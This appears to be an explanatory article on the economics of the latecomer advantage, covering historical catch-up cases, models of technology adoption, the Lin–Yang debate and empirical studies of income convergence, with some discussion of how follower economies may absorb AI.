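# Latecomer advantage and how fast follower economies absorb automation and AI

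## What is the latecomer advantage, and what does it mean to absorb a technology?

The latecomer advantage, also called the advantage of backwardness, is the gain a country makes by adopting techniques that others have already paid to invent and test. Britain spent decades working out how to smelt iron with coke and run a railway. Countries that industrialized later could buy the equipment, hire British engineers and skip most of the failed experiments. In principle, a poor country can therefore grow faster than a rich one. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did so for long enough to become rich, but most poor countries have not.

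A frontier economy uses the most productive known techniques in a given field, while a follower economy uses less productive ones. A country can lead in one field and follow in another.

### What Germany and Russia borrowed

The classic statement of the latecomer advantage is Alexander Gerschenkron's 1952 essay on European industrialization, reprinted in his *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) and, lightly abridged, in *The Globalization and Development Reader* (Roberts, Hite and Chorev, 2015). Gerschenkron, an economic historian, argued that a backward country tends to industrialize differently because it is backward, with faster growth once it starts, heavier industries, and institutions that England never needed. He was responding to Marx's claim that the advanced country shows the less developed one a picture of its own future. He thought this was half true, since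 Germany did follow England's road.

The speed came from borrowing foreign technology. The more foreign inventions a country had yet to adopt, the more it stood to gain from industrializing, provided that it had usable natural resources and had removed obstacles such as serfdom. He credited the American economist Thorstein Veblen, who in 1915 had attributed Germany's rise to its freedom to adopt machine technology ready-made, and Britain's relative decline to the penalty for industrializing first.

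Gerschenkron thought the newest labour-saving equipment suited a backward country well, even where labour was cheap, above all in industries that had to face English competition. Peasants were plentiful, but people who had left the land for good and would keep factory hours were scarce, and training them took a long time. German blast furnaces soon surpassed English ones, and in the early 1900s furnaces in southern Russia, a much poorer place, were overtaking the German ones in equipment. The advantage varied by industry. Neither Germany nor anyone else challenged England's lead in cotton textiles in the nineteenth century, and most latecomers were slow to master machine tools, which required special skills.

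Modern plants were also large, and a country could not sensibly build them one at a time. A railway needs coal mines, and a line from an inland town to the coast is no use half built. Building on this scale took long-term capital. England had industrialized gradually and paid for it out of profits from trade, farming and industry itself, so English banks could stick to short-term lending. German firms had no comparable profits to draw on, so German banks combined ordinary commercial business with long-term industrial finance, an idea they took from the Crédit Mobilier, which the Pereire brothers had founded in France. The banks also sat on companies' supervisory boards and influenced how they were run. They favoured coal, steel, electrical engineering and heavy chemicals, and mostly left textiles and food alone.

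Russia could not have relied on banks as Germany did, because savings were too scarce and fraudulent bankruptcy was so common that nobody would have trusted a bank with a long-term deposit. Industry grew slowly for almost a quarter of a century after the tsar freed the serfs in 1861. Rapid growth began only in the mid-1880s, when the state started building railways on a huge scale. It placed its orders with domestic producers at high prices, gave new enterprises subsidies, credit and profit guarantees, and paid for all this through taxes that reduced consumption. The state played the role that banks played in Germany, and Gerschenkron held that a country's degree of backwardness decided which of them it needed. He saw the same pattern within Austria-Hungary, where banks financed industry in the richer Austrian half, while in Hungary bank lending fell short and the government stepped in. After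 1906, when Russia had become less backward, the state reduced its role and banks in St Petersburg began lending in the German style.

Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, an admiring review, notes that Gerschenkron's theory grew out of successes and has little room for the many countries where development failed. He also notes that it pays too little attention to the classes and interests that compete to control an interventionist state. The big German credit banks were also only one part of the country's banking system. Denmark was backward in 1850 and never had an industrial spurt, which Gerschenkron explained by its poor natural resources and its chance to sell farm produce to England. That may well be right, but with enough such exceptions it becomes hard to say what would count against the theory. It holds up better as an account of how certain latecomers found substitutes for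 what they lacked than as a forecast that latecomers will catch up. Economists' later formal models of catch-up make the advantage conditional in much the same way.

### Who is a follower, and how long catching up takes

Whether China counts as a follower depends on the measure. Its income per head is well under half the American level, even after allowing for lower prices in China, but its factories buy more industrial robots each year than those of any other country. Income per head spreads national output over some 1.4 billion people, a great many of them in farming and low-paid services, whereas robot purchases are a national total, and China has the world's largest manufacturing sector. A Chinese car plant can work at the technological frontier, as southern Russia's blast furnaces once did, while much of the country is decades behind.

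Buying the best equipment is also different from inventing it. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *Technology Diffusion*, point out that a few countries do most of the world's research and development, and that most companies in most countries are well behind the frontier. For those companies, improving their technology means acquiring what already exists.

Convergence is the narrowing of income or productivity gaps between countries, and it is slow even when it goes well. Suppose a leader has an income of $50,000 a head and grows at 2% a year, while a follower has $10,000 and grows at 5%. The ratio between them starts at five and shrinks by just under 3% a year. To find when the two are level, solve

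(1.05 / 1.02)^t = 5, which gives t = ln 5 / ln(1.05 / 1.02) ≈ 56 years.

By then both countries have an income of a little over $150,000 per person. The gap in dollars widens for about the first 24 years, from $40,000 to roughly $48,000. In the first year, for example, the leader adds $1,000 per person and the follower only $500. This assumes that the follower keeps growing at 5% for more than half a century, which very few countries have managed. At 3%, it takes about 165 years to close the same fivefold gap.

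A follower can grow in two ways. It can give each worker more machines and more schooling, or it can get more output from the machines and workers it has. Economists measure the latter with total factor productivity (TFP), the output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. If two bakeries have identical ovens and equally many bakers, and one turns out 1,000 loaves a day while the other turns out 600, the second has 60% of the first one's TFP. For a whole economy the usual formula is

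Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and α is the weight on capital, often about a third. A is TFP. Nobody observes A directly. Economists measure everything else and take what is left over, so A contains technology in the ordinary sense along with management, institutions, waste and any mistakes in the other figures.

This leftover, TFP, has been the hardest part to improve. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Imam and Temple (2026) tracked how countries moved between four levels of each measure over 1,097 five-year periods. Countries at the lowest level took an average of 16 years to leave it for capital intensity, 32 years for human capital (schooling and skills), and 44 years for TFP. These are averages of past movements, and Imam and Temple don't infer a cause from them. Still, poor countries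 have evidently found it easier to accumulate machines and even schooling than to become good at using them.

### From arrival to output

When people say that a technology has "spread" to a country, they may mean that someone there has it, that people use it, that firms use it intensively, or that it has raised output. A country can reach one of these stages without reaching the next, sometimes for decades.

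Tractors have either arrived in a country or they have not. Economists use the term adoption lag for the number of years between a technology's first use at the frontier and its arrival in a given country. Use, in the case of tractors, is the share of farms that work with one at all, which is a crude measure. Comin and Mestieri note that the traditional statistics count a company as an adopter whether one employee uses the new technology or all of them do.

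Comin and Mestieri prefer to measure how intensively a technology is used. For tractors, the measure could be the average number of tractor-hours per farm, which is the share of farms that use a tractor multiplied by the hours on each farm that does. A country where one farm in five hires a tractor for ten hours a year averages two hours, as does a country where one farm in fifty runs a tractor for a hundred hours, though their agriculture is quite different. Intensity of use can matter more than when a technology arrives. Around 1910, according to research by the economic historian Gregory Clark that Comin and Mestieri cite, differences in how intensively cotton mills used their spindles and looms accounted for most of the productivity gap between countries.

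A tractor raises output only if it lets the farmer plough more land, plough it better or at a better time, or free people for other useful work, and only if the gain exceeds the cost of the machine and its fuel.

Sub-Saharan Africa imported tractors but for a long time got little from them. Governments bought them for public schemes, many of which hired the machines out to farmers. Thirty such schemes ran between 1945 and 1987, and they consistently failed. Farmers had little demand for the service, and officials managed it badly. Hire services collapsed, and tractors sat idle or were scrapped.

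Bigot, Binswanger and Pingali, in *Agricultural mechanization and the evolution of farming systems in sub-Saharan Africa*, interviewed farmers at fifty sites in ten countries to find out why so many projects that tried to go straight from the hand hoe to the tractor had failed. Prices explain much of this. A tractor saves labour and helps a farmer work the same land more intensively, but neither benefit is worth much where wages are low and land is plentiful. Elsewhere, farmers had usually gone from hoes to oxen before adopting tractors, but in the humid parts of West Africa the cattle disease trypanosomiasis largely ruled out using oxen.

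Imam and Temple also describe tractors that manufacturers had designed for other wages and other kinds of farm, used in places where credit, fuel and repair shops were scarce. Who bought the machines mattered too. *Agricultural mechanization and agricultural transformation in Africa* reports that private dealers tend to import the machines farmers ask for, and spare parts and mechanics for these are easier to find, while governments choose brands on other grounds.

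This does not fit easily with Gerschenkron's view that latecomers did best with the most modern equipment and that the state played a leading part in the poorest of them. The African schemes had both modern equipment and state support. One difference is demand, since the Russian government bought the rails as well as helping to finance the mills that rolled them, while African governments supplied machines and hoped that farmers would pay to use them. Russian ironworks also had foreign competitors that old methods could not match, whereas African farmers had cheap land and labour, so the hoe was often still the less expensive way to farm.

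National accountants count an idle tractor as part of the country's capital even though it adds nothing to output, so it lowers measured TFP.

Imam and Temple cite the fishermen of Kerala, in southern India, as an example of the opposite case. When mobile phones arrived, they spread quickly among the fishermen, who could now compare prices at several markets before deciding where to land their catch. This required little local research. The boats, buyers and markets were already there, and the phones supplied the information the fishermen lacked.

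Economists call the things a technology needs to be productive its complements. For a tractor, these include fuel, mechanics, credit and a reason to plough more land. For most modern technologies, they include electricity, skills, data and competent management. A country's absorptive capacity is the ability of its firms, workers and institutions to find, adapt and use techniques from abroad. Absorbing a technology means putting it to use in ways that raise output. A country far behind the technological frontier has more techniques to copy, but the gap itself doesn't improve its ability to copy them.

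The gap between a technology's arrival and its effect on output is wider for AI than it was for tractors. A company can release a new model and have users in dozens of poor countries the same day, without ships, ports or dealers. Imam and Temple stress that the skills, data, finance and management needed to make the model productive stay local. But unlike a tractor, a chatbot can explain a manual, diagnose a fault or help a small firm with its accounts, so it may supply some of what it needs to be productive. For Imam and Temple, the outcome depends on how AI affects skills and learning. If AI mainly makes skilled workers more productive, the countries that already have the skills will gain most, and world output can rise without any convergence. If it makes learning and adapting techniques easier where that capacity is weakest, followers can gain ground. The remaining questions are how fast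 AI is arriving in follower economies and how fast they are absorbing it.

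## Why does being behind help some countries and not others?

Growth economists mostly agree that a gap with the frontier makes fast growth possible, and that a country's own characteristics determine how much of the gap it closes. They disagree about which characteristics matter and whether easy copying is harmful in the long run.

### Education and the speed of catch-up

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, started from American farmers. Those with more schooling tended to take up productive innovations earlier, and Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps thought this was because they could make sense of the farm journals and tell a promising seed from a poor one. A farmer with little schooling does better to wait and see how an educated neighbour gets on. (Some of the pattern may just reflect prosperous families who were both progressive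 and able to pay for school, as they conceded.)

Growth theory had until then treated education as something that makes a worker better at a fixed job. For Nelson and Phelps it mattered most where the job keeps changing. They distinguished T, the level of technology producers would have if every new technique spread instantly, from A, the level they actually use. T grows at a constant rate λ, and A follows it:

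dA/dt = Φ(h) · (T − A)

Here h is the average schooling of the people who decide whether to adopt new techniques, and Φ rises with h. Each year producers close a fraction Φ(h) of the gap. Suppose Φ is 0.04 and T is 100. If A is 50, it rises by 2 in a year, which is growth of 4%. If A is 80, it rises by only 0.8, or 1%. If T itself is growing at 2%, A ends up growing at 2% as well, and this happens when it reaches two-thirds of T. In general the gap settles at

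(T − A) / A = λ / Φ(h)

Doubling Φ to 0.08 would raise A to 80% of T. More schooling therefore narrows the gap permanently but raises growth only temporarily. In this model, it has a lasting benefit only if technology keeps advancing, because with λ at zero even badly educated producers would eventually catch up completely.

Some evidence supports that last idea. Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig found that returns to schooling rose with the technological changes of the Green Revolution (cited in Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026, *Technology and Economic Development*).

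Nelson and Phelps were describing producers within one economy. Later economists adapted their model to follower countries by replacing T, its theoretical level of technology, with the world frontier. But schooling can't fully explain why some followers catch up faster than others, and producers in the 1966 model don't weigh the cost of a new technique against the profit it will bring.

### Why countries settle at different levels

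Acemoglu and colleagues build their model around that decision. A country's technology, Q, is the range of intermediate inputs its firms can make, such as bearings, fertilizer or payment software. A wider range makes the same labour more productive, so Q is also the country's TFP. The frontier's range, Q_W, grows at a constant rate. The country's relative position is q = Q/Q_W, so a country with q = 0.25 has a quarter of the frontier's productivity.

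Firms spend money on finding, adapting and installing new techniques. What each dollar brings in is proportional to θ · b(q), where θ is absorptive capacity and

b(q) = q^(−ε)

A single exponent, ε, can represent Gerschenkron's advantage of backwardness. Other things equal, the number of new techniques a country gets per dollar is proportional to the ratio of the frontier's technology level to its own, raised to the power ε. With ε = 1, a country at 10% of the frontier gets five times as many new techniques per dollar as an otherwise identical country at 50%. With ε = 2, it gets twenty-five times as many.

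Firms go on spending until one more technique costs as much as it is worth. The cost is Γ / (θ · q^(−ε)). The worth is the profit a firm can expect to keep, βπ, divided by the interest rate, which in the long run equals ρ + g_W. Setting cost equal to worth and solving for q gives the position where the country settles:

q* = [θβπ / (Γ(ρ + g_W))]^(1/ε)

| Symbol | Meaning | Effect of an increase on q* |
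|---|---|---|
| θ | Absorptive capacity | Raises it |
| β | Probability that a firm keeps its profit rather than losing it to expropriation or corruption | Raises it |
| π | Profit from one technique | Raises it |
| Γ | Cost of a unit of adoption effort | Lowers it |
| ρ | Rate at which households discount the future | Lowers it |
| g_W | Growth rate of the frontier | Lowers it |
| ε | How strongly backwardness eases adoption | Raises it, for a country below the frontier |

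Of these symbols, only g_W affects the country's long-run growth rate. If a badly run country kept growing more slowly than the frontier, its q would shrink towards zero, copying would become almost free, and firms would find it profitable to adopt faster. If a well-run country kept growing faster than the frontier, it would use up the easy techniques and slow down. Both therefore end up growing at g_W, but the badly run country remains further behind the frontier.

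Doubling θ multiplies q* by 2^(1/ε). A country that would have settled at 20% of the frontier settles at 40% if ε = 1, but at only 28% if ε = 2, because with a higher ε copying gets harder more quickly as the country moves up. With the illustrative parameter values that Acemoglu and colleagues use to draw their diagram (θ = 0.02, Γ = 1, βπ = 0.65, ρ = 1%, g_W = 1.5%, ε = 1.1), q* is about 0.55, and raising θ to 0.03 increases it to about 0.80. These numbers are not estimates for any country.

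Countries approach q* slowly. In the model, a country that spends a constant share of its output on adoption grows at g_W · (q*/q)^ε. If ε = 1, the frontier grows at 2%, and q* = 0.6, the country grows at 6% a year when q is 0.2, 3% when q is 0.4, and barely more than 2% when q is 0.55. It takes about 35 years to close half of the remaining distance to q*. The earlier calculation left out this slowdown by assuming that a follower grew at 5% until it caught up with the frontier. A burst of fast growth is therefore not enough to tell whether a country is heading for the frontier or for 60% of it.

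In this version of the model, no country falls further and further behind. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore sketch another, in which a country below some minimum q becomes much worse at absorbing foreign techniques. Countries above the threshold behave as already described, and those below it may settle at a far lower level or lose ground indefinitely. So being behind helps only up to a point, which they don't estimate.

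### What holds a follower back

The terms in the formula multiply, so several moderate weaknesses combine into a large one. With ε = 1, a country that has 70% of the best available θ and 70% of the best β, and gets 70% as much adoption effort for its money, settles at about a third of the position it would otherwise have reached.

Low absorptive capacity is the weakness closest to what Nelson and Phelps had in mind, but it covers more than schooling. Writing about "social capability" in 1986, the economic historian Moses Abramovitz thought a country's potential for catching up was strongest when it was technologically backward but socially advanced. Management is part of this. In a small randomized trial in India, Nicholas Bloom and co-authors found that better management practices raised productivity by improving quality and reducing inventory. Ufuk Akcigit, Harun Alp and Michael Peters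 attribute 11% of the income gap between India and the United States to inefficient delegation, including owners' preference for relatives as managers.

Poor institutions affect adoption through β. A firm that expects to lose half its profit to officials or thieves adopts as little as a firm with half the absorptive capacity. Acemoglu and colleagues find that TFP is higher in countries with a stronger rule of law, using data for 98 countries, and in countries with more university education, using data for 84. They describe these as correlations. Rich countries can afford better courts and more universities, so some of the causation surely runs from wealth to institutions and education.

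Bad rules can also keep workers in the wrong firms. In World Bank surveys of manufacturers, firms at least 26 years old have grown on average to over ten times their starting size in high-income countries, but to only about twice their starting size in low-income countries. Taxes on growing firms, or implicit subsidies to informal ones, would produce a pattern like this, though other causes could too.

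Credit matters because a firm has to pay for a new technique before it earns anything from it. If lenders must spend money on monitoring borrowers, firms pay a higher interest rate than savers receive. In the diagram, savers get 2.5%, and charging borrowers 2.5 points more would halve q* if ε = 1. Gerschenkron admired the German banks for solving this problem. Acemoglu and colleagues are less keen on bank-based systems, which they say often lend to established firms rather than new ones.

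The remaining obstacle would hold back even a well-run country. Inventors mostly work for rich markets, and their inventions may suit poor countries badly, a problem known as inappropriate technology. Susanto Basu and David Weil (1998) modelled frontier techniques that need more capital per worker than poor countries have. In a 2001 model by Daron Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti, rich countries develop techniques for skilled workers, and poor countries have to use them with unskilled workers. As a result, output per worker in the model differs greatly between rich and poor countries even though both have access to the same techniques. The African tractor schemes were an example of inappropriate technology.

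Farming provides the cleanest evidence, because pests differ from place to place for reasons unrelated to government or schooling. Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry compared each crop's pests and diseases in the country where a new seed originated with those in 63 possible destinations. Seeds were less likely to spread to countries that shared fewer of these pests and diseases. They estimate that inappropriate technology explains up to 20% of the differences in agricultural productivity across countries. In his lecture slides *The New (More) Inappropriate Technology*, Acemoglu (2022) uses their counts of biotechnology patents for maize. They found 5,007 patents against the European maize borer, the main threat in the United States and Europe, and five against the maize stalk borer, the main threat in sub-Saharan Africa. The toxins in genetically modified maize work only on certain types of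 insect, so African farmers could not simply borrow the American solution.

Acemoglu warned in the same slides that AI could become the "mother of all inappropriate technologies", because companies in rich countries were using it to save on labour, which poor countries have in abundance. That may well be true of warehouse robots, but I expect it to be less true of chatbots, since a farmer can tell a chatbot about the local pests.

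### From copying to inventing

A country that has copied most of what it can use has to start inventing. Suppose a unit of spending on adoption yields 0.02/q techniques, while a unit spent on original research always yields 0.03, because research builds on the country's own knowledge and not on the gap. Copying then yields more until q reaches two-thirds, after which research yields more.

Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and Fabrizio Zilibotti explained in 2006 why a country might fail to switch from copying technology to inventing it. Copying benefits from heavy investment by established firms and experienced managers, while inventing depends more on backing the right firms and managers and dropping the others. A country at an early stage may therefore benefit from protecting big firms from competition, since their profits pay for investment. But protection also makes those firms rich and influential,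 and they can use that influence to keep it after the country has outgrown the policy. If they do, the country goes on copying with less and less left to copy, and stops short of the frontier.

This is one explanation of the middle-income trap, in which some countries grow to a middling income and then stall. Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Francesca Lotti found something like this mechanism in Italy, where larger firms were more likely to have political connections and to survive, but less likely to innovate. A slowdown alone is weak evidence of a trap, though, because any country slows as it nears its own q*. A country is trapped only if it could go further by changing its rules, which outsiders can't easily observe.

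### Lin, Yang and the latecomer's curse

Yang Xiaokai, a Chinese-born economist, argued in a December 2000 lecture that latecomers suffer from a curse that begins with copying itself. Foreign technology is easier to imitate than foreign institutions, so governments begin with the technology. In Yang's account, growth comes quickly, but rulers then lose interest in reform and officials get used to exploiting unchecked power, which he called state opportunism. Growth fails in the long run as a result. *Economic Reforms and Constitutional Transition* (Sachs, Woo and Yang, 2000) treated economic reform as a small part of a much larger constitutional change.

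Justin Yifu Lin, an economist at Peking University who later became the World Bank's chief economist, replied in Lin (2002), *后发优势与后发劣势* (*Latecomer Advantage and Latecomer Disadvantage*). He estimated that buying a technology costs about a third as much as inventing it. The buyer also avoids the failures, since by his figures 95% of research projects produce nothing patentable and companies commercialize only 10–20% of patents. On constitutional reform, he noted that India had a constitution on the British model but had grown more slowly than China, while Japan and Singapore had reached American income levels without, by Yang's own account, completing the reform. He also pointed out that his opponents credited Japan's nineteenth-century success to constitutional reform but blamed its crisis in the 1990s on the lack of it.

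Lin thought latecomers could suffer a disadvantage, but he blamed their development strategies. A poor country has plenty of labour and little capital. If its government insists on developing steel and heavy machinery, the firms cannot survive competition, so the government props them up with subsidies, cheap credit and controlled prices, and corruption follows. In *发展战略、自生能力和经济收敛* (*Development Strategy, Viability and Economic Convergence*), Lin (2002) reported cross-country regressions in which countries that chose industries to fit their comparative advantage were more likely to converge.

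In *经济改革和宪政转轨* (*Economic Reform and Constitutional Transition*), Yang (2003) answered that institutions decide which strategies governments choose. His best example was the Japanese car industry. The government wanted to restrict it after the war, arguing that Japan had no comparative advantage in exporting cars, but private firms went ahead because the new constitution protected their property. His explanation of India's slow growth was weaker. He blamed a harsh climate and a Soviet-style development strategy, and the second cause is very close to Lin's own diagnosis.

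Lin believed that bad strategy produces bad institutions, and Yang believed the reverse. Lin's regressions can't show which view is correct, because even if Yang was right, well-governed countries would be the ones that chose sensible industries.

Events since have favored Lin. China's economy grew by an average of 8.9% a year between 1978 and 2024 (Lin 2025, *The logic of China's rise*), without the constitutional change Yang had in mind. Sun (2025), in *The limits of economic prediction*, concludes that Yang's predictions largely failed, but that Lin's framework doesn't fully explain China's success either. The former communist countries offer some support for Yang. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, reports that after 25 years, those that reformed rapidly had better institutions than those that reformed gradually. But governments that reformed quickly may have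 been more committed to good institutions in the first place, and better institutions are not the same as faster growth.

In 2019 China's income per head was 22.6% of the American level, which Lin estimates is about where Germany was in 1946, Japan in 1956 and South Korea in 1985. Income per head in each of those countries then grew by more than 8% a year for 16 years, so he thinks China has the potential to do the same until 2035. He expects actual growth of 5–6% a year in that period and 3–4% from 2036 to 2049, by which time Chinese income per head would be about half the American level.

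The weak point in Lin's argument is his choice of comparisons. He attributes the advantage to a country's remaining distance from the rich countries, whereas in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues the distance that matters is the one to the country's own q*. Germany in 1946 was a ruined industrial country with an educated workforce, so it was far below its q*. Many other countries have stood at around a fifth of the American level and stayed there. Lin and Zhang's *后发优势、技术引进和落后国家的经济增长* (*Latecomer Advantage, Technology Imports and Economic Growth in Backward Countries*) has a model in which followers that import technology catch up completely, but whether they do is the point in dispute.

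If China reached half the American level by 2049 under its present political system, that would be strong evidence against Yang's curse, at least for a country of its size. Yang's case would be stronger if Chinese growth stalled well short of that while well-connected firms kept out newcomers, and if countries that had first put limits on their rulers went on to overtake China. A stall alone would not be enough, since Lin could blame it on a return to heavily subsidized industries that don't suit the country. Singapore complicates both arguments because its government faces little political competition yet protects private property well. Singapore has a high β in the formula, but Yang's argument did not separate political competition from property protection.

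## Have poorer countries been catching up?

Since the mid-1990s, poorer countries have on average grown slightly faster than richer ones. They had not done so in the preceding decades, and since 2019 the catching up has stalled outside China and India. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021) uses India to illustrate the change. In 1950 American income per head, adjusted for differences in prices, was 17 times India's. The ratio rose to nearly 30 by 1990, then fell to nine by 2017.

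### How economists test for it

The usual test is whether countries that start out poorer go on to grow faster. Economists take each country's income per head in some starting year and its average growth over the years that follow, and fit a line through the points:

growth = α + β · ln(starting income)

If β is negative, poorer countries grew faster on average. Economists call this unconditional convergence, because the test doesn't account for schooling, government or other differences between countries. If β is negative only when the equation includes such differences, they call it conditional convergence. In that case, each country moves toward its own level, as in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues.

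Suppose β is −0.007, or convergence of 0.7% a year. A country with a tenth of another's income then grows about 1.6 percentage points a year faster (0.007 × ln 10). This advantage shrinks as the gap narrows, and after a century the poorer country would have about a third of the richer country's income.

### The turn in the 1990s

Robert Barro ran this test in 1991 on data going back to 1960 and found no unconditional convergence. Lant Pritchett estimated that the ratio of income between the richest and poorest countries increased fivefold between 1870 and 1990 (cited in Kremer, Willis and You, *Converging to Convergence*, 2021).

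Patel and colleagues tested for convergence from every starting year between 1960 and 2010 up to 2018 or 2019, in three datasets. They found none when they started before 1995, and statistically significant convergence when they started later. Kremer and colleagues measured growth over ten-year periods and found that incomes diverged at 0.5% a year between 1985 and 1995 and converged at 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2015.

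The change is easier to see in the decade averages that Patel and colleagues report. At the start of each decade, they reclassify countries as low-income if income per head is below about 8% of the American level and as middle-income if it is between 8% and 34%.

| Decade | Growth per head, low-income (% a year) | Middle-income | High-income | Share of low-income countries that shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
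| 1960s | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 24% |
| 1970s | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 24% |
| 1980s | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 1990s | 1.3 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 37% |
| 2000s | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 16% |
| 2010s | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 16% |

Most of the change came from poor countries speeding up, partly because fewer of them had disastrous decades. Rich countries also slowed down, and Kremer and colleagues give this more weight than Patel and colleagues do.

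Patel and colleagues conclude there is no middle-income trap. They find that since the mid-1980s, middle-income countries have grown half to three-quarters of a percentage point faster than their starting income would predict. In the table, however, these countries grew more slowly than the other two groups in the 1990s and no faster than poor ones in the 2010s, so their faster growth may be largely limited to the 2000s.

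Convergence has also been very slow. Patel and colleagues estimate a rate of about 0.4% a year across 124 countries from 2000 to 2019. At that pace, a typical developing country would need about 170 years to close half the gap.

Kremer and colleagues looked for an explanation in the measures economists had used to predict growth, such as schooling, investment, inflation and political rights. Poor countries had been moving towards rich ones on 17 of the 20 measures that could be compared over time. The same measures had also become worse at predicting growth. In 1985 a country whose political rights score was one standard deviation higher could expect to grow 0.6 percentage points a year faster over the next decade, but by 2005 the score predicted almost nothing. One possibility is that institutions do serious damage only when they are terrible, rather than mediocre, and fewer countries now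 have terrible ones. Another is that economists in the 1990s had fitted their equations too closely to the data they had. Kremer and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right.

### Catching up with the leaders, or with themselves

Acemoglu and Molina (2022), in *Comment*, object that the simple test is biased. If Switzerland and Kenya had each reached the income level that their own institutions support, and both grew at 2% a year, the test would find no convergence. It would also miss how quickly Kenya might recover if a drought knocked it below its usual path. Acemoglu and Molina therefore give every country its own intercept, known as a country fixed effect. With this change, 88% of countries show convergence, each towards its own level. They also find that the speed of convergence has been steady over the decades, and that the apparent turn in the 1990s comes entirely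 from changes in the bias.

Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, let countries differ in how much they benefit from advances in world technology. A country's long-run growth rate can then differ from the frontier's, so a gap can keep widening indefinitely. Using data for up to 157 countries from 1950 to 2019, they estimate a convergence rate of 0.3–0.6% a year with the simple test, about 3% with fixed effects, and about 11% with their own method.

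These rates measure different things. At 11% a year, a country makes up lost ground in about six years on average, which Pesaran and Smith note is roughly the length of a business cycle. That is about how long it takes to recover from a recession, but far too short for a country to learn to make cars. Pesaran and Smith agree that any convergence between poor and rich countries is very slow.

Kremer and colleagues reply that fixed effects remove the differences between countries that they want to study. When they let each country's intercept change from decade to decade, the intercepts moved closer together after 1990. Barro (2014), in *Convergence and Modernization*, also thinks fixed effects overstate the convergence rate in data that start in 1960. He estimates conditional convergence at 1.7% a year.

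The simple test is the right way to check whether poorer countries have grown faster, and it shows a real, though modest, change. But the critics are right that its slope is not a fixed rule for how countries' incomes evolve. The 170-year figure describes the pace of 2000–2019 and is a poor guide to how long any particular country will take.

### Do factories catch up on their own?

In 2013 the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik reported that manufacturing in poor countries was catching up even when their economies as a whole were not. Using data from UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, he found that output per worker in manufacturing converged unconditionally, at about 2.9% a year. At that rate, a country whose factories had a tenth of the frontier's productivity in 1990 would have reached about 36% of it by 2018. Rodrik concluded that poor countries as a whole were failing to converge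 because they had too few workers in manufacturing and were adding them too slowly.

This supported Nicholas Kaldor's 1967 argument that a developing country should move its farm workers into manufacturing, where productivity was high and grew fast. If factories catch up by themselves, a government can raise national income by moving workers into them, even before it has fixed its courts and schools.

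Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2026), in *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing*, find no such convergence. They use newer data for 1990 to 2018 from the Groningen Growth and Development Centre, covering 68 countries with more than 85% of the world's population. The employment figures rely on population censuses, which count self-employed and informal workers. The data adjust for prices separately in each sector, so that the same shirt counts for as much in Bangladesh as in the United States.

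They regressed each year's growth in output per worker on its level the year before, allowing for good and bad years in the world economy. The table's last column applies their formula to a country that started at 10% of the frontier.

| Sector | β | p-value | Position in 2018, starting from 10% in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | −0.0076 | below 0.0001 | 15.6% |
| Agriculture | −0.0036 | 0.003 | 12.5% |
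| Manufacturing | −0.0015 | 0.66 | 11.0% |
| Market services | −0.0059 | 0.004 | 14.2% |

Market services include shops, transport, finance and business services. A p-value of 0.66 means that if there were no convergence, an estimate at least this far from zero would occur about two times in three.

Rodrik had used different countries and years, so Herrendorf and colleagues compared the two datasets for the 48 countries that both studies covered from 1995 to 2005. The UNIDO data still showed convergence of 1.8% a year, while the Groningen data showed divergence of 1% a year. Rodrik had also converted currencies at market exchange rates because he had no price data for manufacturing. When Herrendorf and colleagues used market exchange rates for all 68 countries, they found convergence of only 0.5% a year, so prices explain little of the difference.

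They think the main reason is who gets counted. UNIDO's figures come from surveys that often leave out small or unregistered firms, and registered firms may not report workers they employ off the books. Suppose a clothing factory reports all of its 100 workers. Ten years later it has the same output and workforce, but 20 of the workers are now off the books. It reports only 80, so its measured productivity rises by a quarter.

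To see how much this matters, they divided UNIDO's count of manufacturing workers by Groningen's for 30 countries. In more than 40% of these countries, UNIDO's count averaged less than half of Groningen's. Measured productivity tended to grow faster where this ratio had fallen. When they dropped the countries where it had fallen by nine percentage points or more, the convergence Rodrik found was no longer statistically significant.

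That last test is only suggestive, because dropping countries makes any result less significant. The comparison of the same 48 countries is stronger evidence. The Groningen data have weaknesses too, since statisticians have to estimate much of what informal workshops produce. Rodrik had said that his finding applied only to formal manufacturing, and large modern factories in poor countries may well be catching up while the workshops around them are not. But a government that wants to move millions of people off farms also needs to know whether the workshops are catching up.

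The result weakens one argument for industrial strategy, that factories can be counted on to catch up simply because they are factories. Among the 31 poorest countries in the sample, those with a larger share of workers in manufacturing in 1990 did not have faster productivity growth afterwards, and neither did those that increased the share most. Moving people off farms still raises output, because farming productivity is so low. In 1990 it made little difference whether they went into factories or market services, but by 2018 services offered the larger gain. A government can still have good reasons to promote manufacturing, such as exports.

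### Getting out of the bottom group

An average can improve while the countries at the bottom stay where they are. Imam and Temple's count of how often countries moved between four groups can show whether this happened. For TFP, they set the boundaries at 65%, 88% and 104% of the American level, which were the quartiles in 1975. They kept these boundaries fixed, so a country moves up only by closing part of the gap, not by overtaking another country.

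Of the 1,097 five-year periods, 449 began with a country in the lowest group, and in 88.6% of those the country was still there at the end. If the chance of leaving is 11.4% every five years, the average wait is 5 / 0.114, which gives the reported figure of 44 years. The same method produced the figures of 16 years for capital and 32 for human capital.

This calculation makes the simplifying assumption that a country's chance of moving depends only on the group it is in now, not on how long it has been there. The results are also sensitive to the method. When Imam and Temple counted moves over ten years instead of five, the average wait for TFP fell to 30 years. When they used much lower boundaries (20%, 40% and 70%), it fell to eight years. The number of years is therefore a rough measure of how persistent low productivity is.

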